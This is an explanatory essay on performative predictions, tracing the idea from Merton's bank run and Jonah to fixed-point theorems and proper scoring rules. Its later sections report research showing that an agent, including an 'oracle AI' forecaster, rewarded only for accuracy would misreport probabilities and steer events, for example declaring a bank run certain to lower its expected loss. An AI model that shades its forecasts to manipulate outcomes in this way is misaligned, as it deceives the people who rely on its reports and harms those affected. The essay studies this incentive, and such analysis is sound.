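# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions: should forecast accuracy be an agent's objective?

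## What are self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions?

A self-fulfilling prediction is one whose use brings about the event it predicts, and a self-defeating prediction is one whose use prevents that event. Computer scientists call both "performative predictions", meaning predictions that affect the outcomes they are about; philosophers usually call such predictions "reflexive". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", carries out an act instead of describing one. Forecasts about elections, epidemics, examinations, loans and share prices can all affect their own outcomes, because people act on them.

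The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained it with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing and holds much of its money in assets it can quickly turn into cash. Then a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors queue to take out their savings, the queues frighten other depositors, and the bank fails because it cannot repay everyone at once. The rumour was false when it started, and Merton stipulates that without it the bank would have survived for many years.

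The standard example of a self-defeating prediction comes from the biblical book of *Jonah* (United States Conference of Catholic Bishops translation). The prophet Jonah enters the city of Nineveh and announces that it will fall in forty days. The people believe him, proclaim a fast and put on sackcloth, and God spares the city. Jonah is furious. As Eagleton (1988) retells it in *J.L. Austin and the Book of Jonah*, he looks like an idiot because the end he proclaimed never came, even though his warning prevented it. On Eagleton's reading, a prophet of doom succeeds only if his warnings do not come true. Merton called this type of prediction the "suicidal prophecy" and set it aside in a footnote.

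In *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, the logician John Venn argues that even with perfect foresight, Jonah could not have publicly announced what he foresaw. If he had foretold that the people would repent and escape, they might never have repented. Venn thinks the difficulty comes from announcing the prediction, since a forecaster who keeps quiet, or confides only in outsiders, can be right about everything. He contrasts this with the Nautical Almanac, whose publication has no effect on the paths of the planets. He also suggests that a forecaster could avoid the problem by making a hypothetical statement that covers either alternative. This is now called a conditional forecast, a forecast of what would happen under each action that people might take.

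### Definitions

Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that then makes the false idea true. He applied the concept mainly to racial discrimination. White trade unionists shut Black workers out of their unions, arguing that they were strikebreakers, which left many of them little choice but to take strikebreaking jobs. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had admitted Black workers.

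The requirement that the belief start out false can be hard to apply. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the case of police who attack an unruly crowd because they believe it is violent, after which the crowd fights back. It is difficult to say whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand. Biggs therefore replaces the test of falsity with a counterfactual one, asking whether the crowd would have dispersed if the police had believed something else and held back. He adds the condition that at least some of those involved must mistake the belief for a mere reflection of the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to do so, but they know this, so on Biggs's account the convention is not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

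King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drop both conditions. Their short definition is "a prediction with its outcome realized due to how it was employed". In their longer version, a person or machine treats the prediction as credible, someone uses it, the use affects a system that is sensitive to it, and the predicted outcome occurs for that reason. Publishing a prediction is one way of using it, but a teacher who silently expects more of a pupil is also using a prediction, and so is a computer that passes a forecast to another program.

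This broader definition suits the question of what a forecaster should aim at because it includes forecasters who understand the effect of their forecasts, and these are the ones who can choose what to do about it. Merton's condition, read strictly, excludes a forecaster who foresees the effect and announces a figure that already allows for it. Biggs's condition excludes cases in which everyone understands the effect.

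### Kinds of effect

A well-known experiment in an American school, by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, provides the usual setting for the finer distinctions. The researchers gave teachers the names of about a fifth of the pupils and said that a test had marked these children out for remarkable intellectual gains. In truth they had picked the names at random. Eight months later the named children had gained significantly more on an IQ test than the others. King and Mertens use variations on this case to separate three relations between a prediction and its outcome:

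- A *transformative* prediction changes whether the outcome occurs. A pupil who would otherwise have done badly does well because the teacher, expecting success, set harder exercises.
- An *operative* prediction produces an outcome that would have occurred anyway. The harder exercises are what in fact lead the pupil to succeed, but without them the same pupil would have found some other source of motivation and succeeded through that.
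- A *self-securing* prediction guarantees the outcome without producing it. The teacher is disposed to mark a favoured pupil generously, but the pupil's work is so good that the generosity never comes into play.

King and Mertens count only transformative and operative predictions as self-fulfilling. Telling these two apart requires knowing what would have happened without the prediction, which is often hard to find out. Experiments can help, though Biggs points out that teachers in later repetitions of the school study may well have grown suspicious of psychologists who gave them lists of gifted children. He regards such experimental results as a lower bound on the effects beliefs can have.

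A prediction can change either the outcome itself or how the outcome is measured. If the pupil works harder and learns more because of the prediction, the outcome has changed, which King and Mertens call *substantive* sensitivity. If the pupil learns no more than before but the teacher, expecting good work, marks the essay kindly, only the measurement has changed, which they call *interpretive* sensitivity. The scope for interpretive sensitivity depends on how the prediction is worded. A teacher has leeway in judging whether a pupil has "succeeded", but little in judging whether the pupil has answered forty of fifty multiple-choice questions correctly.

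Biggs would not count every case of kind marking as self-fulfilling, since he requires that the pupil become able and not just seem so to the teacher. Much of the disagreement disappears once the predicted event is stated exactly. Lenient marking fulfils the prediction "this pupil will get a high mark" but not "this pupil will learn a great deal". Similarly, if a police force sends extra patrols to a street with a high crime forecast, their effect on the forecast depends on what it predicts. If it predicts recorded crime, the patrols may fulfil it by recording offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If it predicts crime measured independently of the patrols, they may defeat it by driving offenders away.

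### The response function

A single function, called the response function, can represent most of this. Let p be the forecast probability of an event, and let f(p) be its true probability once the forecaster has announced p and people have reacted. For a comet's return, f is flat because the chance is the same whatever anyone announces. It is also flat if nobody believes the forecast or nobody acts on it.

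When a forecast tends to fulfil itself, f rises with p, and when it tends to defeat itself, f falls as p rises. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the death. A forecast that a discharged patient will probably be readmitted soon can prompt extra care that keeps the patient at home. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe another self-defeating forecast, in which a navigation system names the fastest route, many drivers take it, and the route becomes congested.

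A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a fixed point as a prediction that accurately reflects the forecaster's beliefs after it has been made. In a slightly simplified version of Merton's story, the bank has at least two fixed points. A confident forecast that it will survive leaves it standing, and a confident forecast that it will fail brings it down if depositors believe it. In Nineveh, if the people repent when told that doom is certain and carry on sinning when told that safety is certain, both forecasts are wrong. This leaves open whether some forecast between the two would be right.

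The response function f depends on institutions as well as psychology, and people can change it. Merton reports an average of 2,276 bank suspensions a year in the United States in the years around the 1929 crash, against 28 a year in the twelve years after Congress set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws. The other laws and a changing economy also played a part, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of insurance. But a depositor who is sure of being repaid has no reason to join the queue, so insurance flattens f, which means that a rumour of failure does much less to cause one.

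The function f can fail to show that a forecast caused the outcome. In the operative case, the pupil succeeds whichever forecast the teacher hears, so f is flat even though the forecast caused the success. This omission matters little to a forecaster deciding what to announce, since no other announcement would have changed the result, but it matters more to anyone asking afterwards who or what was responsible.

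### Scoring a forecast

Treating accuracy as an objective requires a way to measure it. A scoring rule is a formula that scores a probability forecast according to what then happens. A common choice is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and a lower loss is better. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8, the loss is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not.

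The Brier loss is attractive because, in ordinary circumstances, it gives a forecaster no reason to shade the truth. Take a forecaster who believes that the probability is 0.8. Reporting 0.8 gives an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.17, and reporting 1 gives 0.2. In general, if q is the probability of the event, the expected loss from reporting p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

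The first term measures how far the report is from the true probability and is zero when p equals q. The second measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when q is one half. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report maximises the expected score or, when the rule is a loss, minimises the expected loss.

That guarantee assumes that the prediction cannot influence the outcome, an assumption that Oesterheld and colleagues state and then relax. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also criticizes the standard model for neglecting the effect of predictions on the underlying probability. In the formula above, q was a fixed number. If forecasts have effects, q is f(p), and the report changes both terms at once. A forecaster can then lower the expected loss by moving the report closer to the probability, or by choosing a report that makes the event more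 predictable.

When a forecast can change the outcome, it is less clear what counts as an honest report. Suppose a patient has a 0.8 chance of returning to hospital if nobody intervenes, and a forecast of 0.8 prompts extra care that cuts the chance to 0.5. The forecast was correct until the staff read it. Its expected Brier loss is now 0.3² + 0.25 = 0.34, more than double the 0.16 it would have been without the intervention, even though the patient is better off.

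### Three roles for accuracy

An agent (a person, institution or machine that chooses among actions) can care about accuracy in different ways. One way is to treat accuracy as a *goal*, a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about. The agent then wants the forecast to match the event, whether by improving the forecast or by altering the event. If accuracy were its only goal, it would have no objection to a bank run that made its forecast correct.

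Accuracy may instead be a *standard* that the agent's beliefs must meet. A belief that fails the standard is defective and the agent should revise it, but the standard gives the agent no reason to change the world to make the belief true. King and Mertens similarly say that the purpose of practical prediction is to identify likely outcomes, not to steer events towards them. However, the standard may not determine which forecast to announce, because in the case of Merton's bank, a forecast of survival and a forecast of failure could each meet it.

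Accuracy may instead be a *means* to another goal. The hospital wants its patients to stay well, and it wants good forecasts because they show where to send the nurses. On this view, a warning that prevents the disaster has succeeded, and it doesn't matter that the forecast turned out wrong. The obvious worry is that people may stop trusting a forecaster who picks numbers for their effects. According to Fybish and Susnjak, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi similarly warns that letting values shape predictive models may undermine the models' credibility.

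The choice among these roles makes almost no practical difference to the makers of an almanac. They cannot move the planets, so they can reach the goal only by meeting the standard, and the same figures serve sailors best. When forecasts affect what they predict, the right announcement can depend on which role accuracy plays, so an agent needs to know which role it should play before making one.

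## Can a public forecast be accurate if people react to it?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") that public forecasts of the economy could not be correct. One of his objections was that economies are too complex to show regular patterns. He also held that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*), an objection that would apply even to a forecaster who understood the economy perfectly.

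Morgenstern illustrated the point with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. Holmes can ride to the end of the line at Dover or get off at a station on the way. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off early, but if Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on, and so on endlessly. Anyone who published a forecast of where Holmes would get off would have the same problem, because Holmes could read it and choose the other station. In a passage quoted in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), Morgenstern adds that only an arbitrary decision, never knowledge, can break this chain of guesses, and that the people concerned would have to foresee that decision too.

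### The fixed-point answer

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the social scientist Herbert Simon answered this doubt in separate articles. They accepted that announcing a forecast can change the outcome, but argued that this need not make the forecast wrong. The forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance by announcing a fixed point of the response function f, a figure that is still correct after people react. Both articles use a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer to prove that a fixed point exists if the reaction is continuous and bounded. The reaction is continuous if f has no jumps, so that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome, and bounded if the outcome stays within fixed limits.

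When the forecast is a single probability, the proof needs only the intermediate value theorem. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the true probability exceeds the forecast. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g(0) = f(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = f(1) − 1 ≤ 0. If f is continuous, so is g, and a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere. At that point f(p) = p, so the forecast is accurate. Brouwer's theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

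Probabilities and vote shares are always bounded, but prices need not be. If the price of wheat always ended up one pound above whatever the forecaster announced, f would be continuous and no forecast would be right. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied the market for a typical commodity, in which suppliers base their expectations partly on the public forecast. If they expect a high price, they may produce more, which lowers the price. A forecast is correct if the announced price is the one that results after suppliers hear it.

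Simon's case was an election poll, which may draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Let p now be the share of the vote that a forecaster predicts for a candidate and f(p) the share that the candidate then receives. Suppose that the candidate would receive 0.45 if nobody published a forecast, and that voters join the leader according to

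f(p) = 0.45 + 0.2(p − 0.5).

If the forecaster publishes 0.45, the candidate looks likely to lose, some supporters abandon them, and the result is 0.44. Publishing 0.44 instead gives 0.438, which is closer but still not an exact match. The forecast is correct when the result equals it, so f(p) = p, which gives 0.8p = 0.35 and p = 0.4375. An underdog effect of the same size reverses the sign, so f(p) = 0.45 − 0.2(p − 0.5) and the correct forecast is about 0.458.

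In both versions, a forecaster who kept correcting the figure for the voters' last reaction would approach the correct forecast. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to be about such a series of corrections. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it. A correct forecast can exist even when successive corrections lead away from it. Suppose the underdog effect is very strong, with 1.5 in place of 0.2 and the result capped at 0 and 1. The correct forecast is then 0.48. But if a forecaster starts at 0.45 and publishes each result as the next forecast, the results are 0.525, 0.4125 and about 0.58, and they eventually swing between 0 and 1. The forecaster could find the correct figure directly by solving the equation, but only if they knew f.

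### Reactions that jump

If the probability of an outcome does not change continuously with the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simple example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The authorities impose social distancing if and only if the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds 1/2. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. Any forecast of 1/2 or less therefore leads to a certain outbreak, and any forecast above 1/2 leads to none. Every forecast misses the true probability by at least 0.5, even if the forecaster knows exactly how the forecast affects the outcome. Boeken and colleagues propose a conditional forecast instead, which gives the chance of an outbreak with distancing and the chance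 without it.

The jump causes the difficulty, and a more gradual reaction removes it. Suppose the chance that the authorities act rises steadily from 0 when the forecast is 0.4 to 1 when it is 0.6. Between those values f(p) = 3 − 5p, and a forecast of 0.5 is correct because the authorities then act half the time and the outbreak happens half the time. The same reasoning applies to Nineveh. If the chance that the people repent rises continuously with the probability of doom that Jonah announces, some intermediate forecast is right. If they all repent when that probability reaches a threshold, and none do below it, no forecast he makes can be right.

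Holmes can escape the endless chain in a similar way. Suppose the two stations are equally good for him, and he tosses a coin whenever the published chance of Dover is exactly one half. Then a forecast of one half is correct. The coin toss is an arbitrary decision of the type Morgenstern described, but a probability forecast can allow for it without anyone foreseeing how the coin will land. Morgenstern helped develop this idea in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), written with the mathematician John von Neumann, which returns to the Holmes and Moriarty example and has the players choose at random. The coin toss doesn't help a forecaster who has to name a station, since Holmes can always go to the other one.

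### Is continuity a fair assumption?

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon should not have used continuous variables, because voters come in whole numbers and each either votes for a candidate or does not. Aubert also doubted that pure mathematics could establish a fact about society, and he thought the proof redundant, since everyone already knew from experience that published election forecasts sometimes come true. The physicist John Barrow repeated the point about continuity in his book *Impossibility*. The economist Steven Durlauf, reviewing the book, wrote that this objection "completely misses the point". Barrow (1998) answered in *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

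Barrow is right that the theorem does not strictly apply, but how much this matters depends on how people react. Suppose that in an electorate of 10,000, each voter who responds to the forecast does so at a different level of it. The result then moves one vote at a time, and some forecast is within one vote of being correct. But suppose instead that 2,000 voters abandon the candidate together when the forecast passes 50 per cent, cutting the candidate's share from 60 to 40 per cent. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 10 percentage points. Discrete individual choices therefore cause little error, provided that large numbers of people do not switch at the same point. An official trigger, such as the rule for social distancing, has the same effect as many people switching together.

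Accuracy also depends on the form of the forecast. Michael (2015), in *Introspective Forecasting*, studies forecasters who must choose from a finite list of labels, such as "ill" and "well". He proves that if the announcement makes any difference to the situation, there are possible worlds in which every available forecast defeats itself. In other worlds, only some situations have a fixed point, and the proportion that do is the highest accuracy any forecaster can reach.

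Grunberg and Modigliani thought that their conditions normally hold in the social world. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. This result casts doubt on any general assurance that the conditions hold, but it does not show that they usually fail.

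A more philosophical objection appeared alongside Aubert's, in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982). According to this article, Simon's argument depends mainly on assumptions about society, not on mathematics. The article also objects to treating people's use of social knowledge as a marginal irregularity to be corrected for. This criticism is partly right, because the proof assumes that one function f describes how people will respond, but people can learn how the forecaster works and change their response, as Moriarty would. The theorem still holds wherever reactions are regular enough for such a function to exist.

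### Can the forecaster know the reaction?

*Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) quotes Grunberg and Modigliani as saying they had shown that if a correct private prediction is possible, meaning one kept from the people concerned, then a correct public prediction is possible too. They concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting are those of private prediction.

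That conclusion is too optimistic in practice. As Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, a public forecaster in their model must know every equation that governs the market and how far suppliers will believe the announcement, so the forecaster might never find a correct forecast even if one exists. Palacio-Vera also cites Rothschild's 1964 study of farm prices, in which the price settles in stable conditions if the public forecast is perfect, but never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is imperfect.

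In the election example, correcting for the wrong reaction can produce a larger error than making no correction. Suppose voters join the leader, but the forecaster believes that they favour the underdog and publishes 0.458. The candidate receives about 0.442, an error of nearly 0.017. Publishing the private figure of 0.45 would have produced an error of 0.01. A forecaster could make this mistake, because researchers still dispute whether bandwagon or underdog effects are the norm, according to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*. However, the literature review that Rochberg reports found no evidence that polls and early results have a large net effect on elections, and some evidence of several small ones. That evidence is old, but where effects are this small, f is nearly flat and a forecaster loses little by ignoring them.

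A forecaster can sometimes learn f by experiment. In Michael's scheme, the forecaster spends a training period announcing labels at random and recording what follows each one, much as a clinical trial assigns treatments at random. Under certain conditions, the forecaster can then come close to the highest attainable accuracy. The forecaster needs many similar occasions and must be willing to announce forecasts that nobody believes. A hospital might have enough occasions, but a country holds few general elections. Rochberg notes that predictions matter most for events too large to reproduce under controlled conditions.

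Palacio-Vera offers another solution, a model with two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a group contains enough hermits, and people partly correct their expectations after each mistake, behaviour settles at a level that does not depend on what anyone forecast. The forecaster can then publicly predict that level without knowing how many people will believe the forecast, although it may be wrong until behaviour settles.

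A group made up entirely of trackers has no such stable point. If they fully believe a forecast of how many people will cooperate, they make it come true, so a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not. The obstacle is that they may not fully believe it. In Palacio-Vera's example, a forecaster announces that 7/8 of the group will cooperate, knowing that the outcome will be half the announced figure. The public forecast is therefore wrong, even though the forecaster privately predicts the correct figure, 7/16.

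### More than one correct forecast

When people copy one another, more than one forecast may be correct. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.1 if the published probability of failure is below 0.5, and with probability 0.9 otherwise, because a forecast of 0.5 or more sets off a run. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are then both correct. The function f from the published probability to the actual one jumps at 0.5 but still has fixed points, so continuity is sufficient for a correct forecast to exist but not necessary.

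Several forecasts can still be correct when people react gradually. If the probability of failure rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 as the forecast goes from 0.4 to 0.6, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are still correct, and 0.5 becomes correct as well. A forecaster who keeps revising the forecast to match the past failure rate may reach a different one of these depending on the starting forecast.

Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier loss if both are correct. A correct forecast's expected loss is q(1 − q), where q is the true probability, so it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in both cases. But the bank will probably survive under one forecast and fail under the other. A forecaster who knows f exactly and cares only about expected accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that makes survival likely.

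## What would an agent do if only accuracy were rewarded?

In the bank example, we assumed the forecaster would announce one of the two correct forecasts. An agent that cares only about its accuracy score may do better by announcing an incorrect one.

Suppose an agent wants only to minimise its expected Brier loss, and suppose it knows the response function f. The formula for the expected loss then has f(p) in place of a fixed probability:

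f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term on the right is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. The second is the unpredictability of the outcome, which the agent can reduce by announcing a forecast that pushes the event towards certainty. The agent scores equally well whether the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to.

### A worked example

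Suppose an agency forecasts whether a company will default on its debts. Lenders read the forecast and charge the company more when the figure is high, which makes default more likely. Let

f(p) = 0.4 + k(p − 0.4),

where k is the strength of the agency's influence. Each percentage point added to the forecast adds k percentage points to the true chance of default. As long as k is below 1, the only fixed point is 0.4. An honest agency announces 0.4 and has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

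Now let k be 0.25. If the agency announces 0.35, the true chance of default falls to 0.3875. The forecast is wrong by 0.0375, which adds about 0.0014 to the loss. But the unpredictability falls from 0.24 to about 0.2373, so the expected loss is 0.23875, the lowest possible. The gain is tiny, but the reason for it is general. The loss grows with the square of the error, so a small error adds very little, while the unpredictability falls roughly in proportion to the change in the forecast.

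When k is 0.5, the best forecast is 0. The true chance of default is then 0.2, and the expected loss is 0.20, with 0.04 from the forecast's error and 0.16 from the unpredictability of the outcome. So the agency announces that the company cannot default, though it knows the chance is one in five.

The table gives the best forecast for several values of k. In every row, an honest forecast of 0.4 would have an expected loss of 0.24.

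| Influence k | Best forecast | True probability | Error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.417 | 0.396 | 0.021 | 0.2396 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.3875 | 0.0375 | 0.23875 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The first row is a self-defeating case. For example, a regulator might rescue companies that look likely to fail, so a higher forecast makes default less likely. The agency then exaggerates the danger because doing so lowers the true probability of default.

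Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives a simple rule for the size of the error. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, then

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 1/2),

where f′(p) is the slope of f at p. The forecast is exactly right only if the agent has no influence at that point or if the best forecast happens to be one half.

When k is 0.5, an agency that pursues accuracy announces 0, which leaves a 0.2 chance of default, so it neither reports what it believes nor makes its forecast come true. When k is 0.9, announcing 0 cuts the chance of default from 0.4 to 0.04. The forecast is then nearly right, and the agency's record would look much better than an honest agency's.

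The company is lucky here. If the only correct forecast had been 0.6 instead of 0.4, then by the same reasoning an agency with a k of 0.5 would have announced that default was certain, which would have raised the probability of default to 0.8.

An agent of this type may also prefer an incorrect forecast when several correct ones are available. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts bank runs, with

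f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct. The expected Brier loss is 0.24 for the middle one and 0.09 for the other two. But if the system announces that a run is certain, the true probability is 0.946 and the expected loss is 0.054, the lowest available. A system that minimised its expected Brier loss would therefore announce that a run is certain.

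### Do other scoring rules avoid the problem?

Replacing the Brier loss with another proper scoring rule would not necessarily keep the agent honest. Under a strictly proper rule, only the honest report gets the best expected score, but this guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues find that assumption stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who assumed that the forecaster cannot "influence the predicted event". Chan dropped the assumption and showed that strictly proper rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world. His results concern two-outcome forecasts and particular forms of f.

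Oesterheld and colleagues prove more general results about an expert, human or machine, who knows f and reports probabilities for a finite list of outcomes. They are partly interested in proposals for "oracle AI", a system that would only make predictions and would not act on goals of its own. They call a report performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score once its own effect on the outcome is counted. Their first result is that for every strictly proper scoring rule, and every forecast p\* that gives every outcome a positive probability, there is a response function whose only fixed point is p\* but under which some other report has a higher expected score. Under the function they construct, any change in the forecast produces a slightly smaller change in the true probabilities.

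Let G(p) be the expected score of a correct forecast of p. The proof starts from the fact that G is strictly convex for every strictly proper rule, meaning that its graph curves upwards throughout. Under the Brier loss, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is lowest at one half and rises towards both ends. Under other strictly proper rules, the lowest point may be elsewhere.

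If f(p) = p, every forecast is correct, and because G curves upwards, some other forecast p′ scores better than p\*. If the influence then weakens slightly, every true probability moves a little towards p\*, and only p\* is still correct. But p′ is only slightly wrong and its expected score has changed only slightly, so if the weakening is small enough, p′ still scores better than p\*. In the company example, with p\* = 0.4 and k = 0.9, a forecast of 0.1 gives a true probability of 0.13 and an expected loss of 0.114, less than half the honest forecaster's 0.24.

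This shows that no strictly proper rule is safe for every f, but not whether failures are rare. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore consider an f drawn at random from a wide class of smooth functions. With probability 1, no forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability is both correct and performatively optimal. The rule for the size of the error shows why, since an exactly correct report requires a coincidence, such as a slope of exactly zero at the right place.

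The theorem does not show how often real forecasters are tempted to misreport. Its assumptions give probability zero to any f that is exactly flat, but many real forecasts have no appreciable effect on what they predict. It also requires exact correctness, so an error in the fourth decimal place would count as a failure. Finally, the expert must consider its own influence when choosing what to report. An expert that treated the true probabilities as fixed would have no incentive to misreport.

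### How large are the errors?

For a forecast of a single event, the rule for the Brier loss is a special case of

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

Here G′(p), the slope of G, measures how much the agent gains by making the event more likely, and G″(p), the curvature of G, measures how heavily the scoring rule penalises a misreport. The error is large when forecasts have strong effects, when the agent has much to gain from changing the event's probability, or when the rule penalises misreports only lightly.

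Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar relation to bound the error for any number of outcomes. For a single event and the Brier loss, the error is at most half the steepest slope of f. If changing the forecast by one percentage point never moves the true probability by more than 0.2 points, the best report is off by at most 10 points. So when an agent has little influence on the event, its best report is only slightly dishonest.

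The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, and developers commonly train language models on an equivalent loss. Under this rule, the error is at most about 0.22 times the steepest slope, less than half the bound for the Brier loss. In the example of the company with k = 0.5, the best report is about 0.18, while the true probability is about 0.29. The agency still understates the risk, but it no longer gives default a probability of 0, because the penalty would be infinite if the company then defaulted.

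Small differences in probability can still matter a lot when the event is rare. With the same slope of 0.5, if an agent's best report under the logarithmic rule is one in a thousand, it believes the chance is more than four in a thousand. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise find that the errors remain large near 0 and 1 when they compare odds instead of probabilities.

A bound on the error also does little to limit how far the agent moves the event's probability. In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the only correct forecast is 0.8. Below that point, f has a slope of 0.97, so a forecast of 0 produces a true probability of 0.024. Under the Brier loss, the honest forecast of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.16, while the forecast of 0 has an expected loss of 0.024. The agent would therefore announce that the event will not happen and be almost right, but it would have prevented an event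 that was likely under the honest forecast. They prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule. If the slope can come arbitrarily close to 1, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the only correct one can be almost 1, the largest gap possible between two probabilities.

To see what happens between the extremes, they ran simulations with the Brier loss. They began with two outcomes and a linear f with a slope between 0 and 1, and varied the position of the fixed point. For slopes up to 0.5, the largest error they found equalled the theoretical limit, which is 0.25 at a slope of 0.5. For steeper slopes the largest error fell, because nearly every forecast comes close to fulfilling itself.

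They then generated 1,000 random linear functions for forecasts with five possible outcomes, and obtained results for 948 of them. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities. On this measure, an error of 0.1 could mean that one probability is about 0.07 too high and another about 0.07 too low.

| Five-outcome simulations | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
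|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from best report to true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from best report to fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

The errors were usually well below the theoretical limit for the given strength of influence. The position of the fixed point mattered somewhat more than the strength of the influence. The best report tended to be less accurate when the fixed point was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances.

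In what they call a toy model, Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that errors above 5 to 10 per cent are common. In their random worlds, the chances of each outcome can vary considerably depending on which outcome the forecaster declares certain. Few real forecasters have that much influence, so the simulations are better evidence that a capable and highly influential agent could gain by misreporting substantially than that existing forecasters do so.

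### Designing a rule to keep errors small

The error depends on the ratio G′(p)/G″(p), so the designer of a scoring rule could try to make that ratio small everywhere. For events that either happen or don't, Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential scoring rule, under which the expected score of a correct forecast grows exponentially with p. If G(p) = e^(Kp), for instance, the ratio is 1/K at every p. If the slope of f has an upper limit, a large enough K makes the error as small as the designer likes.

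Such a rule rewards accuracy heavily at some probabilities and hardly at all at others. If the slope is at most 0.5 and the designer will tolerate an error of 0.01, K must be 50, and a small misreport is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is near two thirds as when it is near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could sensibly pay a human expert millions of dollars in one range and a few cents in the other. An AI system trained this way might also learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. They prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has the same defect, which grows exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks.

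The exponential rule also gives the agent a strong incentive to influence the event. The agent's expected score rises with the event's probability, so if several forecasts would be correct, it does best by choosing the highest. In the newspaper example, it would choose the forecast close to 0.9 and make a bank run likely. A mirror-image rule would favour the forecast close to 0.1, but to choose between the two rules, the designer must already know which outcome is better. An agent can therefore be almost perfectly honest and still steer events, and Oesterheld and colleagues regard the incentive to do so as undesirable even when the forecasts are accurate.

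With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f of a given steepness. A forecast of three outcomes, such as the winner of a three-way election, corresponds to a point in a triangle. Correct forecasts with the same expected score form contour lines in the triangle, like points of equal height on a map. Oesterheld and colleagues take a short, nearly straight stretch of one contour and construct an f for which moving the report along the contour moves the true probabilities across it, towards higher scores. The forecaster loses less expected score by misreporting than it gains from the shift in the true probabilities, so the report with the highest expected score is wrong. With only two outcomes, forecasts lie on a line, so the true probabilities cannot move sideways in this way.

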